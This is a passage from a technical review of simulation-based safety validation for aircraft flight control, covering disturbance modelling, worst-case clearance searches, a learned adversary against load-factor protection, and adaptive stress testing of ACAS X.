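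Huang's experiment suggests that training with detailed airflow simulation is sometimes unnecessary. Huang trained neural networks to hover simulated drones in five kinds of wind, from still air to a detailed airflow simulation, and then tested each network in all five. For a 0.83-kilogram racing drone, crash rates ranged from 0 to 14 percent, and training with simple one-minus-cosine gusts worked about as well as training with detailed airflow. The choice of training wind mattered more for a 27-gram drone, which the same wind accelerates about 16 times as hard. Its crash rates in one kind of turbulence ranged from 36 to 58 percent, depending on the training wind.

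These results are about training a controller, and each figure for the racing drone comes from 50 flights, too few to draw conclusions about a one-in-a-million gust. They support using wind models that need little computation to look for weaknesses, but not to estimate how often a weakness would cause a crash.

### Errors in sensors, pilot commands and aerodynamic data

Researchers usually model sensor errors as Gaussian noise drawn independently at each step. In both of their F-16 studies, Delecki and colleagues disturb six measured quantities, the three attitude angles and the three rotation rates, at each of 200 steps, so describing the disturbances in one flight takes 1,200 numbers.

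Independence keeps the mathematics simple because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), which deals with self-driving cars, uses a slightly more general version in which each disturbance may depend on the current state. Under either assumption, an error that lasts the whole flight is a very improbable coincidence, unless the state includes a variable that carries the error from one step to the next.

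Real sensors do have lasting errors. Abou Haidar, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *Azimuth Pointing and Momentum Management for a Lightweight High-Altitude Balloon Payload*, model a gyroscope as

measured rate = true rate + b_k + noise, with b_(k+1) = b_k + a small random change

so that the bias b wanders slowly. To find the size of each part, they left the gyroscope still for eight hours, took 50 readings a second, and calculated its Allan deviation, which compares averages over windows of different lengths. Averaging over a longer window reduces the noise but not the drift. A motionless gyroscope can't show the effects of vibration in flight, however, and a stuck angle-of-attack vane, which has contributed to accidents, may be wrong from take-off to landing.

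Warner and colleagues simulated the largest sensor errors that the truck's specification allows. They did this instead of measuring their sensors because they considered real sensor noise complex, skewed and expensive to characterise. The simulated errors are Gaussian and grow with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error in perceived position along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The researchers argue that any sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

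Pilot commands are harder to model with a probability distribution because they depend on what the aircraft is doing. Pulling the stick fully back, for example, is very rare in cruise but quite likely after a terrain warning. Braun and colleagues avoided the problem by letting their adversary move the stick without restriction, which can show that a dangerous sequence exists but not how often a pilot would fly it. The closest thing to a statistical model of pilots is in a mid-air collision test by Delecki and colleagues. They drew the other aircraft's starting position and motion from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come near each other. The adversary then controlled how fast that aircraft climbed or descended.

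Errors in the aerodynamic model usually take the form of a percentage,

C = (1 + δ) · C_table

where C_table is the coefficient from the wind-tunnel data and δ stays the same for the whole flight. If the lift coefficient is 40 percent too low, the wing needs about 1.7 times the angle of attack for the same pull. An aircraft that should have recovered at 9 degrees would need 15.

The F-16 benchmark gives ranges for these errors, such as ±40 percent, but no probabilities within them. The ranges are enough to test whether a failure exists, but not to estimate how likely it is. Suppose a crash needs all six coefficients to be in the worst tenth of their ranges. If every value in the range is equally likely, the probability is one in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve with ±40 percent at three standard deviations, it is about one in ten trillion.

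In practice, engineers often choose such distributions by judgement. Abou Haidar and colleagues gave their payload's inertia a standard deviation of 10 percent and its damping 50 percent. Flight data can at least show whether the choices are reasonable. In *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models Using Flight Test Data*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas propose a statistical test of a simulation with uncertain parameters and demonstrate it on a small unmanned aircraft. The test is equivalent to a standard robust control calculation for simple linear systems, and they add Monte Carlo simulation for nonlinear systems.

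### Fitting a model to flight data

The balloon project shows the whole process of fitting a disturbance model, though for a hanging payload rather than an aeroplane. The payload carries a light source for calibrating telescopes and must point within 8 degrees of the telescope below while the wind twists it. Abou Haidar and colleagues needed a model of the twisting force, or torque.

On 7 May 2026 a payload flew with no pointing control and turned freely up to an altitude of 22.75 kilometres. A gyroscope recorded its rotation. Differentiating the record gave the angular acceleration, and multiplying that by the payload's inertia gave the torque. Because no controller was running, all of the torque came from outside the payload. Recordings from a normal aircraft are harder to use, because they mix the effect of the wind with the autopilot's response to it.

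They then split the torque into two parts:

- The steady part always pushes the same way and is proportional to air density. To estimate it, they measured the change in the payload's angular momentum over two-minute windows, which is long enough for gusts to mostly cancel out, and took the median.
- The gusting part averages zero, but has far more extreme values than a Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was 7.7, where a Gaussian has zero.

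Kurtosis gives a rough idea of how likely an extreme gust is, though it doesn't determine the exact probability. If the torques follow a Student's t distribution with the same kurtosis, a value five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 700 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

The method generates new gusts by breaking the recorded ones into waves of different frequencies, shuffling the timing of the waves and recombining them. This produces a different sequence each time while keeping the spectrum and the distribution of gust sizes. Apart from the adjustment for altitude, no simulated gust can therefore be larger than the largest in the recording. Shuffling also breaks up any organised structure, such as a gust front. These limitations matter little for tuning a controller but a lot in a search for rare failures.

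The test was a second flight on 27 May, this time with a spinning wheel to control the pointing. In both the simulation and the flight, the wheel repeatedly reached its speed limit and recovered, and pointing improved as the air got thinner. Abou Haidar and colleagues conclude from a plot of one simulated ascent beside one real one that the modelled disturbances are realistic, but the two don't match closely on every measure. The longest stretch of steady pointing was 15 minutes in simulation and just under 8 in flight, though the flight stretch might have lasted longer if the balloon hadn't burst.

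Huang cites two similar studies of aeroplanes. One estimated the parameters of a three-dimensional gust model from airborne laser measurements of the wind, and the other used flight data to reconstruct the disturbances met by a large airliner. According to Huang, both quantify how far real turbulence departs from the stationary Gaussian models. *Extreme Aerodynamics* (2025) notes that ordinary weather data are usually much too coarse to capture the gusts that matter to a small aircraft. Airliner records are biased because crews fly around storms.

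Correlation also makes a recording less informative than its length suggests. Huang's detailed airflow simulation covered 600 seconds, but near the ground the wind stayed similar for about 3.6 seconds at a time, so the record held only about 165 independent samples, too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand gust. Madden calculated that just checking whether a Dryden generator reproduced its own formula would take 17 million points in one test case, or about ten days of simulated flight.

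### Why correlation in time matters

Suppose a roll sensor's error has a standard deviation of one degree, and a recovery fails if the average error over 200 steps exceeds one degree. If the errors are independent from step to step, they mostly cancel. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07 degrees, so an average of one degree is 14 standard deviations out. If the error is instead a constant bias, drawn once from the same distribution, the average equals the bias, and one degree is only one standard deviation out.

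| How the error behaves | Probability that its average exceeds one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Independent at every step | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Correlated over about 20 steps | 0.009 |
| Drawn once, then constant | 0.16 |

At any single step, all three errors follow the same bell curve. A tester who fits only the standard deviation to sensor data therefore can't tell which row applies, even though the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁴.

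Few real failures depend on a simple average of the errors, but aircraft respond slowly enough to smooth out rapid errors, so a lasting error generally does more harm than jitter of the same size. In the balloon, similarly, the gusts largely cancelled out, while the steady torque kept speeding up the wheel until it reached its maximum speed.

The assumption about correlation also affects which failures a search will find. Under independent Gaussian noise, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability of the flight by z²/2. An error of one standard deviation that lasts for 200 steps lowers it by 100, while a single error of five standard deviations lowers it by only 12.5. A search for the most likely failure will therefore tend to find short bursts of error at sensitive moments. The adversary of Delecki and colleagues, which raised the roll error just before the pull-up, fits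 this pattern, although the timing also reflects when the controller is most vulnerable. If the tester had modelled the error as a constant bias, an error of one standard deviation would have lowered the log-probability by only 0.5 for the whole flight, and the search could have identified a badly aligned sensor as the most likely cause of a crash.

A failure described as "likely" is likely under a particular disturbance model, so the claim is only as reliable as that model's representation of how long errors last.

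This also weakens the argument of Warner and colleagues that a sensor within specification is at least as safe as the simulated one. A sensor can be more accurate than the specification requires at every step and still be far more dangerous over a whole flight. For example, if a sensor's error has half the permitted standard deviation but stays constant throughout a flight, its average error over 200 steps exceeds one permitted standard deviation with probability 0.02. For the noisier sensor in the specification, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁵.

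Testers can include correlation and still calculate the probability of a flight as a product over steps. The adversary can choose the independent numbers that go into a Dryden filter, which turns them into correlated gusts. For a constant bias, the simulation can draw the value once at the start and store it as part of the state. Adding a bias to each of the six F-16 measurements would raise the number of disturbances from 1,200 to 1,206.

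The tester can then recalculate a failure's probability for several plausible correlation times with little computation. If the probability stays about the same, the tester can reasonably call the failure likely or unlikely. If it ranges from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.16, more simulation won't show which value is right, and someone has to measure how long the sensor's errors last.

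## Searching for the worst case against envelope protection

Testers who don't trust their disturbance model can still search for the worst case. They set limits on the gusts, pilot commands and model errors, then look for the combination within those limits that pushes the aircraft furthest out of its flight envelope. Engineers developed this method for clearance, the process of showing that a flight control law meets its safety criteria for all allowed inputs and uncertainties.

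### Clearance as a maximisation problem

Joos (2009), in *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search*, describes clearance as checking that a set of criteria stay within their limits for every permitted variation in the aircraft, the pilot's inputs and the flight condition. Suppose c is one such criterion, for example the peak load factor, and c₀ is its limit. The control law passes if

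max c(p) ≤ c₀, taken over all p in P

where p lists everything the tester may vary and P is the set of allowed values. Maximising c is the same as minimising robustness, which in this notation is c₀ − c.

Searching for the worst case is appealing because, as Braun and colleagues explain, a control law that passes in its worst case needs no tests of milder ones. But it is hard to know whether a search has found the worst case. If an optimiser finds a flight whose load factor exceeds the limit, the control law has failed in simulation, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

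This calculation does not account for how likely a disturbance is, though other searches favour likely ones. It gives a full pull on the stick with a perfectly timed gust the same weight as a gentle turn in light turbulence.

### From grids to global optimisation

The simplest way to look for the maximum is to pick a few values for each uncertain parameter and simulate every combination. Diepolder (2021), in *Optimal Control Based Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, writes that such grids and ordinary Monte Carlo simulation are in many cases still the most popular methods. Engineers look hardest at the corners of the grid, where every parameter is at one end of its range, because worst cases often lie there. But a grid can miss a violation that falls between its points, and each added parameter multiplies the number of simulations.

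Varga, in *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, measured this computing time for a simulated combat aircraft, checking its stability margins at eight flight conditions and 51 angles of attack. With two values for each of six parameters, the grid has 2⁶ × 8 × 51 = 26,112 points. Checking only the points inside the aircraft's envelope took seven hours on a 400-megahertz computer. Fifteen parameters would have taken 512 times as long, or about five months. An optimiser handled all 15 in about 15 hours, although the grid was faster with only five parameters. The optimiser also found many unsafe conditions that had passed the six-parameter analysis.

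Varga's optimiser was a gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the criterion worse and stops when no small change makes it worse still. It may therefore stop at a local peak instead of the overall worst case. Global methods such as genetic algorithms keep many candidates at once, combine the worst of them and add random changes, which makes them slower but less likely to get stuck. In one study that Diepolder reviews, optimisers searched for a fighter pilot's pitch and roll commands, each described by ten numbers, that would make the aircraft exceed a load-factor limit. The gradient method did well at first but then got stuck at a local peak. Differential evolution, a global method, did better than a genetic algorithm.

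In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite used global optimisation to search for the worst combination of pilot inputs and aircraft parameters. This matters because the most dangerous command for the nominal aircraft may not be the most dangerous for one with, say, a weaker elevator.

### The shape of a worst-case input

A pilot's command over ten seconds is a curve, and describing it finely takes many numbers. Optimal control theory offers a shortcut by predicting what shape the worst curve will have. In a linear model, the angle of attack at time T is

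α(T) = α₀(T) + ∫₀ᵀ g(T − t)·u(t) dt

where α₀ is the angle of attack without any input, u(t) is the pilot's command and g(τ) is the effect that a brief command has τ seconds later. To make α(T) as large as possible, u must be at its maximum whenever g(T − t) is positive and at its minimum whenever it is negative. Engineers call such an input "bang-bang". Suppose the nose swings up and down with a period of four seconds, so that g changes sign every two. The worst command then reverses every two seconds, which builds up the motion in the way that well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing.

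In *Flight control law clearance using worst-case inputs*, Diepolder, Gabrys and colleagues (2016) applied this theory to a twin-engined aeroplane with a flight control system from the Technical University of Munich. They used separate linear models for pitching and sideways motion, and searched for the stick, pedal and gust inputs that would take the aircraft furthest past its limits on angle of attack and sideslip. They then checked the predicted input shapes with a numerical optimiser.

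| Input | Limit under test | Worst-case shape |
|---|---|---|
| Stick | Angle of attack | Mostly full forward or full back, with intermediate positions when the elevator reaches its limits |
| Vertical gust | Angle of attack | Switches between maximum and minimum |
| Pedals | Sideslip | A repeating trapezoidal wave at the Dutch-roll frequency |
| Sideways gust | Sideslip | Switches between maximum and minimum without a regular period |

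The Dutch roll is an aeroplane's natural side-to-side oscillation, in which it yaws and rolls together, so the pedal result is another example of the swing effect. Sideways stick commands had very little effect on sideslip. The effect of gusts on both angles depended strongly on the gust's shape.

The intermediate stick positions come from the physical limits of the control surfaces. An elevator can move only so far and so fast, and once it reaches a limit, a larger command has no further effect. Diepolder and colleagues found that these limits can also make the worst case more extreme. This is plausible because a controller whose elevator is already moving at full speed can't respond any faster to a new disturbance.

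Another advantage of linear models is that the search becomes a linear programme when the aircraft's parameters and the end time are fixed, as Diepolder's thesis shows. Standard methods find the global maximum of a linear programme, so if that maximum is below the limit, the model is guaranteed to stay within it. But envelope protection is far from linear because it clips commands, switches between control modes and changes which quantity it tracks near a limit. Braun and colleagues therefore expect linear analysis to be insufficient and trained an adversary on the full nonlinear simulation instead.

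### An adversary against a 7 g limit

The aircraft was a simulated turboprop demonstrator designed to fly in any attitude. Above a certain speed, pulling its stick fully back commands the maximum load factor of 7.0 g, and the software shapes this command to avoid overshooting the limit. The designers accepted that a gust could still push the aircraft past 7.0 g and wanted to know how far, particularly in comparison with the ultimate load factor of 10.5 g, which is one and a half times the limit.

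Each simulated flight lasted eight seconds and began from the same steady condition. Every half-second, the adversary chose one of three stick positions (fully forward, centred or fully back) and one of three wind commands, which raised the vertical wind by 10 metres per second, lowered it by 10, or left it unchanged. The vertical wind could never exceed 10 metres per second in either direction, and it moved smoothly to each new value.

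That makes nine options at each of 16 decisions, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ sequences. Many are duplicates, because a command to strengthen a gust already at its maximum has no effect. If the air is still at the start, about 7 × 10¹³ distinct sequences remain, and simulating them all at one second each would take about two million years.

Braun and colleagues used deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each step, training moves this estimate closer to

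r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor of at most one. Nearly all the reward in this test came at the end of the flight, and the formula carries its value back one step at a time to the earlier choices. At first the adversary picks actions mostly at random. Later it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

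The network received 22 numbers, including the aircraft's motion, the wind, the load factor, five warning flags and the time. It did not receive the contents of the controller's internal memory or the highest load factor so far, on which the final reward depended. Including the time probably made up for some of this missing information, since every flight started from the same conditions. Braun and colleagues suggest that a trained adversary could in principle be used from other starting conditions, but their result covers only one.

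For comparison, the designers of the control law were asked for the worst situation they could imagine. They proposed a dive to gain speed, then a sharp pull to full back stick, then a gust from below when the load factor reached 7.0 g. In simulation this produced 9.3 g.

The adversary also dived and pulled, but it began the pull with a downward gust, even though such a gust reduces both load factor and airspeed. When the aircraft reached its maximum load factor, the adversary reversed the wind, and the load factor rose to 9.6 g. The best flight was number 1,587 of 3,250, after about three and a half hours of simulated flying.

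Braun and colleagues believe the first gust works by building up error in the controller's integrators. An integrator adds up the difference between the commanded and actual load factor over time, and the controller uses the total to remove lasting errors. While the gust pushes the aircraft down, the load factor is too low, so the total grows and the controller adds more nose-up command. When the wind reverses, that extra command takes time to disappear.

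Pitch attitude before the wind reverses may also contribute, because the aircraft needs its nose higher to hold 7 g in sinking air than in still air. If the wind then changes from 10 metres per second downwards to 10 upwards, the angle of attack increases by about 8 degrees at 280 knots near sea level, compared with 4 degrees for the designers' gust. The reversal takes two steps, which gives the aircraft some time to respond. But the same problem would arise with any controller that holds its load factor well in a downdraught, with or without integrators. Engineers could separate the two effects by replaying the adversary's inputs and resetting the integrators just before the wind reverses.

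### Keeping out careless flying

A search that ignores likelihood can return a flight that no pilot would make. Because it returns only the worst result, an absurd manoeuvre can hide a slightly milder one that might happen. Braun and colleagues addressed this by distinguishing "care-free" from "care-less" handling. A care-free control law lets the pilot move the stick abruptly without watching the load factor. The pilot still has some responsibilities, which on this aircraft include keeping the speed below 280 knots.

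The aircraft's overspeed protection predicts the speed six seconds ahead and can change the pilot's commands, but the pilot can override it. In steep dives and at more than 60 degrees of bank, the protection is only advisory, because test pilots found intervention a nuisance during agile flying. The adversary could exploit this by pointing the aircraft straight down, accelerating to just under 280 knots and pulling fully back at the end of the eight-second test. The load factor would be very high, and the aircraft would exceed its speed limit just after the test ended.

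The reward therefore included three penalties:

- 2 points off at every intermediate step with the speed at or above 280 knots
- 2 points off if the speed was at or above 280 knots at the end
- 2 points off if any speed protection was active or giving advice at the end

The rest of the reward was the highest load factor in g, so each penalty offset 2 g. The penalties discouraged careless flying but did not forbid it. A flight that reached 11.7 g and broke one rule once would have scored higher than the 9.6 g flight. The adversary's best flight never exceeded the speed limit and ended with every flag off, although it overrode the overspeed protection earlier.

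Whether to use rules like these should depend on what the test is for. They are reasonable for checking whether the load-factor protection works when the pilot flies as the designers intended, but less suitable for studying accidents, where a disoriented pilot may well fly too fast and pull too late. Running the search again without the speed penalties would show how much of the structural margin depends on the pilot's airspeed control.

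The wind limit of ten metres per second is easier to defend, because it is about 33 feet per second, well below the US reference gust of 56 feet per second at sea level. The adversary's weather is unusual in its timing, with a downdraught that turns into an updraught when the aircraft is most vulnerable.

### How much the extra 0.3 g adds

The adversary's result is 3 percent higher than the designers' guess, but the margins change by more than that. The excess over the 7.0 g limit grows from 2.3 to 2.6 g, and the distance to the ultimate load factor of 10.5 g shrinks by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9 g. Both flights stay below the ultimate load factor, so an engineer would reach the same conclusion about the structure from either.

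The comparison is also a weak test of the learning method. The designers supplied one scenario, and a few hundred simulations with slightly different timings for the pull and the gust might have recovered some or all of the 0.3 g. Braun and colleagues report neither this refinement nor a random search. A random search with the same 3,250 flights would have taken little computation, though it would probably have been easy to beat. If a good attack needs the right choice at eight of the 16 decisions, random draws will produce it about once in 43 million flights. A genetic algorithm choosing the same 16 actions would have been a more demanding comparison.

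Nor is 9.6 g necessarily the maximum. Braun and colleagues say so themselves, and the design of the test gives several reasons to expect something higher:

- The adversary could change its inputs only every half-second, while the best moment to reverse a gust may fall in between.
- It had no stick positions between centred and full deflection, and the linear theory says that intermediate positions can be worse when the elevator reaches its limits.
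- It had no ailerons or rudder, and the aerodynamic coefficients stayed at their nominal values.

Some of these are easy to change. Adding three positions each for aileron and rudder would bring the total to 81 actions, and Braun and colleagues had used the method successfully with up to 100. For uncertain coefficients, they suggest an outer optimiser that varies the aircraft while a trained adversary supplies the inputs. They also suggest starting conventional optimisers from the adversary's flights, which the optimisers could then refine by adjusting the timings.

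The result depended heavily on settings such as the network's design, the learning rate and the scaling of the reward. Finding good settings presumably took further training runs, which the number of flights doesn't include. The last 1,663 flights brought no improvement, so the adversary may have been close to the maximum or stuck short of it.

The most useful result is probably the opening gust from above, because the designers had not thought of it and it gives them something specific to check in the controller. Braun and colleagues propose asking real pilots to produce the worst manoeuvre they can and comparing the results with the adversary's, to build confidence that the adversary is at least as harsh as a person.

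### Speed protection, stalls and departures

A later study gives stronger evidence that a learned search can find a design mistake. In *Worst-Case Analysis of Complex Nonlinear Flight Control Designs Using Deep Q-Learning* (2023), Braun and four co-authors tested the function that limits the speed of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft while its hover control law is active. The adversary found manoeuvres with which a pilot could exceed the limit.

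The researchers traced the violations to a coupling term that the designers had left out of the protection. Coupling means that motion in one direction affects motion in another. For example, if an aircraft yaws while flying forwards, some of its forward speed becomes sideways speed relative to its nose. The designers then revised the controller. This result is more useful than finding a slightly higher peak in a protection that was already adequate, because it led to a correction in a system that engineers were using to develop a real prototype.

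There seems to be no published experiment in which a learned adversary tries to stall an aircraft or make it depart from controlled flight. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, say reinforcement learning has identified "worst-case maneuvers causing aircraft departures", but the work they cite is the speed-protection study already discussed. Antonakis and Kraïem tested their protection on departures produced by a person at the controls.

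Studies using optimisers without learning have gone further. Besides the linear work of Diepolder and colleagues, Diepolder describes nonlinear studies in which global optimisation methods varied a fighter's aerodynamics and mass distribution to make it exceed its angle-of-attack limit during a ten-second pull-up. Braun and colleagues suggest training separate adversaries for angle of attack, load factor and sideslip. A search for angle-of-attack violations wouldn't need an accurate stall model, because the protection's limit normally lies below the critical angle, but predicting what happens after the stall would require one.

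### Combining the worst case with random runs

Two recent studies at the German Aerospace Center show how engineers use worst-case search in an actual clearance. The aircraft, HAP-alpha, is an uncrewed solar-powered aeroplane that has a 27-metre wingspan and weighs only 136 kilograms. It flies at an equivalent airspeed of about 10 metres per second, so near the ground an updraught of 2 metres per second adds 11 degrees to its angle of attack.

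In *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (2025), Weiser first ran automated tests of every control mode, including tests with gusts and stuck control surfaces. About 4 percent failed. Some of these were false alarms, in which envelope protection intervened as intended but the test was recorded as a failure because the aircraft did not follow its command. The most serious failures came from gusts that pushed the aircraft out of its envelope faster than full deflection of the control surfaces could bring it back.

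Next, a genetic algorithm combined with a local search varied 11 quantities: six aerodynamic coefficients by up to 15 percent, the centre of gravity, the altitude, the airspeed, and the length and direction of a gust. The search found cases in which the aircraft broke three of six limits. The load factor reached 2.39 g, above the limit of 2 g, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed by 8 percent. In the third case, it slowed to about 4 percent below its stall speed.

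Weiser then fixed the aerodynamic coefficients and centre of gravity at the values from each of these three cases and ran 3,000 random simulations with each set, varying only the altitude, airspeed and gust. Another 3,000 used the nominal aircraft. None of the 12,000 flights was worse than the worst case from the optimiser. This is good evidence that the optimiser had found the most dangerous flight conditions for those sets of coefficients, but weaker evidence that no other set would be worse, because the random runs covered only four.

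In the random runs, the aircraft broke its speed and stall limits only with the coefficients that the optimiser had chosen for those limits. For load factor, the four sets of coefficients gave almost identical results, so the gust and the flight condition were responsible. Weiser concluded that more tuning of the controller was unlikely to help and that operators should avoid such gusts instead.

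This result weakens part of Weiser's reasoning. In all three worst cases, nearly every coefficient was away from its nominal value, and Weiser took this as reassurance that these cases wouldn't occur if the aerodynamic model was more accurate than assumed. That may be right for stall and overspeed. But if the coefficients hardly affect the load factor, a more accurate model would do little to keep it within its limit.

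Weiser and Kier (2026), in *HAP-ALPHA*, took the process up to clearance for a first flight. They ran the worst-case search over the full flight envelope and again over a smaller one, with altitude below 500 metres and starting airspeed limited to 10 metres per second.

| Criterion | Limit | Worst case, full envelope | Worst case, first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle (degrees) | 7 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
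| Sideways load factor (g) | 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.12 |
| Vertical load factor (g) | 2 | 2.39 | 2.0 |
| Highest airspeed ÷ maximum permitted | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Stall speed ÷ lowest airspeed | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Tail bending moment (newton-metres) | 110 | 103 | 82 |

Four criteria fail over the full envelope and none fail in the smaller one, although the vertical load factor has no margin left. The worst-case bank angle was 8.6 degrees in both studies, but it passed in 2025 and failed in 2026 because the limit dropped from 10 degrees to 7.

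Weiser and Kier accepted the full-envelope violations for a first flight because these occurred only when several rare conditions coincided. The speed and load-factor violations began 1 metre per second outside the normal airspeed range, a distance the researchers had allowed as a safety margin. These violations also required a very strong gust and unfavourable errors in the aerodynamic model.

Weiser and Kier estimated the chance of exceeding a load limit by multiplying two probabilities. The first was the chance of meeting any worst-case gust in the aircraft's few hours of flying, for which they suggested an upper bound of one in a thousand. The second was the chance of exceeding the limit in such a gust. Their 1,000 random flights, all with worst-case gusts, were enough to measure rates down to about one in a thousand, which gives a product of one in a million. Both factors are uncertain,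 because the first is a judgement and 1,000 flights without an exceedance rule out only rates above about three in a thousand. One load, bending at the wing root, exceeded its limit in 0.5 percent of the flights, which gives five in a million. The random flights also led the team to improve the sideways control law.

The work on the turboprop makes clear a limitation of the German searches. Each simulated flight in the worst-case search contained a single gust, described by its length and direction, so the optimiser could not test a downdraught followed by an updraught.

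## Searching for the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the failure that is most likely under the disturbance model, whereas a worst-case search ignores how likely a disturbance is. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, to test software that keeps airliners apart. Most of its results in aviation still come from such systems.

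### The objective and the reward

The method treats a simulated flight as a sequence of decisions. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance, the simulation moves forward and the system under test responds. The adversary's task is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), provided that the flight ends in failure

where s_t is the state at step t, x_t is the disturbance and p is its probability density under the disturbance model.

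A learning algorithm needs rewards during the flight, not a condition on its outcome. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore use:

- a fixed bonus, R_E, if the flight ends in failure
- −d if the flight ends safely, where d is a distance from failure, such as the flight's robustness
- log p(x_t | s_t) at every other step

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a sum of rewards is what reinforcement learning maximises.

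The original reward gave every safe flight a value of minus infinity, which matched the objective but left the search mostly random until it found a failure. For their experiments, Lee and colleagues replaced minus infinity with a penalty based on the closest distance. The reward still doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so after the first crash the adversary only searches for a more likely one.

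Suppose an aircraft pulling out of a dive takes 12 seconds to reach its lowest point, which in still air is 6 metres above the ground. Each second, the air rises or sinks at a new random speed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and carries the aircraft with it. A crash requires the air to sink by 6 metres in total. Compared with still air, a gust of w metres per second lowers the log-probability by w²/2. With a bonus of 100, the scores are:

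| Sinking air | Log-probability | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 m/s for one second | −18 | 100 | 82 |
| 1 m/s for six seconds | −3 | 100 | 97 |
| 0.5 m/s for all 12 seconds | −1.5 | 100 | 98.5 |

The long run of weak gusts wins. Its probability density is e^16.5, or about 15 million, times that of the single strong gust.

The most likely failure here consists of weak gusts because a gust has the same effect on height at every second. More generally, if a gust of size x at step t lowers the aircraft by w_t x metres, the most likely way to lose a total of D metres is to make each gust proportional to w_t, which lowers the log-probability by D²/(2Σw_t²). If a controller is vulnerable for only a few steps, as with the F-16's roll error, the most likely failure involves short bursts instead.

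Without the bonus, the single-gust crash would score −18 and the harmless flight −6, so an adversary that had found only that crash would choose still air. Measuring the clearance in feet would reverse the order, because the harmless flight would score about −20. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that testers generally set the bonus to zero, which makes the scale of d important.

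### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the collision avoidance prototype as a compiled program with hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues worked around this by having the adversary choose random seeds, the numbers that initialize a simulator's random number generator. From a given state, the same seed always produces the same disturbance. A list of seeds therefore determines the whole flight, and the search can return to any earlier moment by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds up to that point.

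Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each branch is a seed. On each simulated flight it starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward that followed from choosing the branch, N is the number of visits to the current point and n is the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has neglected. If a point has fewer than kN^α branches, the algorithm adds a new random seed. On leaving the known part of the tree, it finishes the flight with random seeds, then updates Q along the path.

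In the main ACAS X experiment, k was 0.5, α was 0.85 and each search ran 2,000 flights. These settings give about 320 seeds for the first step, each tried about six times on average, so a typical flight was probably still largely random after the first few steps.

Seeds also have no useful order, so finding that seed 41 produces a dangerous gust gives no information about seed 42. Because every seed draws from the disturbance model, the search can find rare sequences of ordinary disturbances but will seldom try an extreme disturbance. Its 2,000 flights of up to 50 steps contain at most 100,000 draws per disturbance, while a Gaussian disturbance exceeds five standard deviations in a given direction about once in 3.5 million draws.

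Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbance from the current state. The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. For example, if sinking air was harmful late in one dive, it will probably be harmful late in a similar one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced this approach in a simulated driving test, where it found more probable failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. Corso and colleagues think learned policies suit long simulations, but warn that training can be fragile and may need many runs.

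Tree search only needs to reset the simulator, step it forward and set its seed, whereas deep reinforcement learning normally needs to read the state and set the disturbance directly. For both methods, the simulator must return the probability of each disturbance, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. Moss and colleagues point out that "black box" therefore describes the system under test but not necessarily its simulated environment. NASA's open-source tool, AdaStress, has separate interfaces for black-box and grey-box simulators.

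### ACAS X

ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For two-aircraft encounters, they drew starting positions from a statistical model fitted to US radar data and kept them fixed during each search. The disturbances were the pilots' own commands to turn, climb or accelerate. Simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise.

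The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. The search also found one in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using half as many simulations per encounter. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18 percent is not a collision rate. The search may also have missed near collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

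Many of the failures resulted from timing. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an advisory, so that pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even rarer than their model predicts, because real crews get an earlier traffic alert that the simulation left out.

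In the most interesting failure, three aircraft were all instructed to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without a hint, which is good evidence that the method can find a real design flaw.

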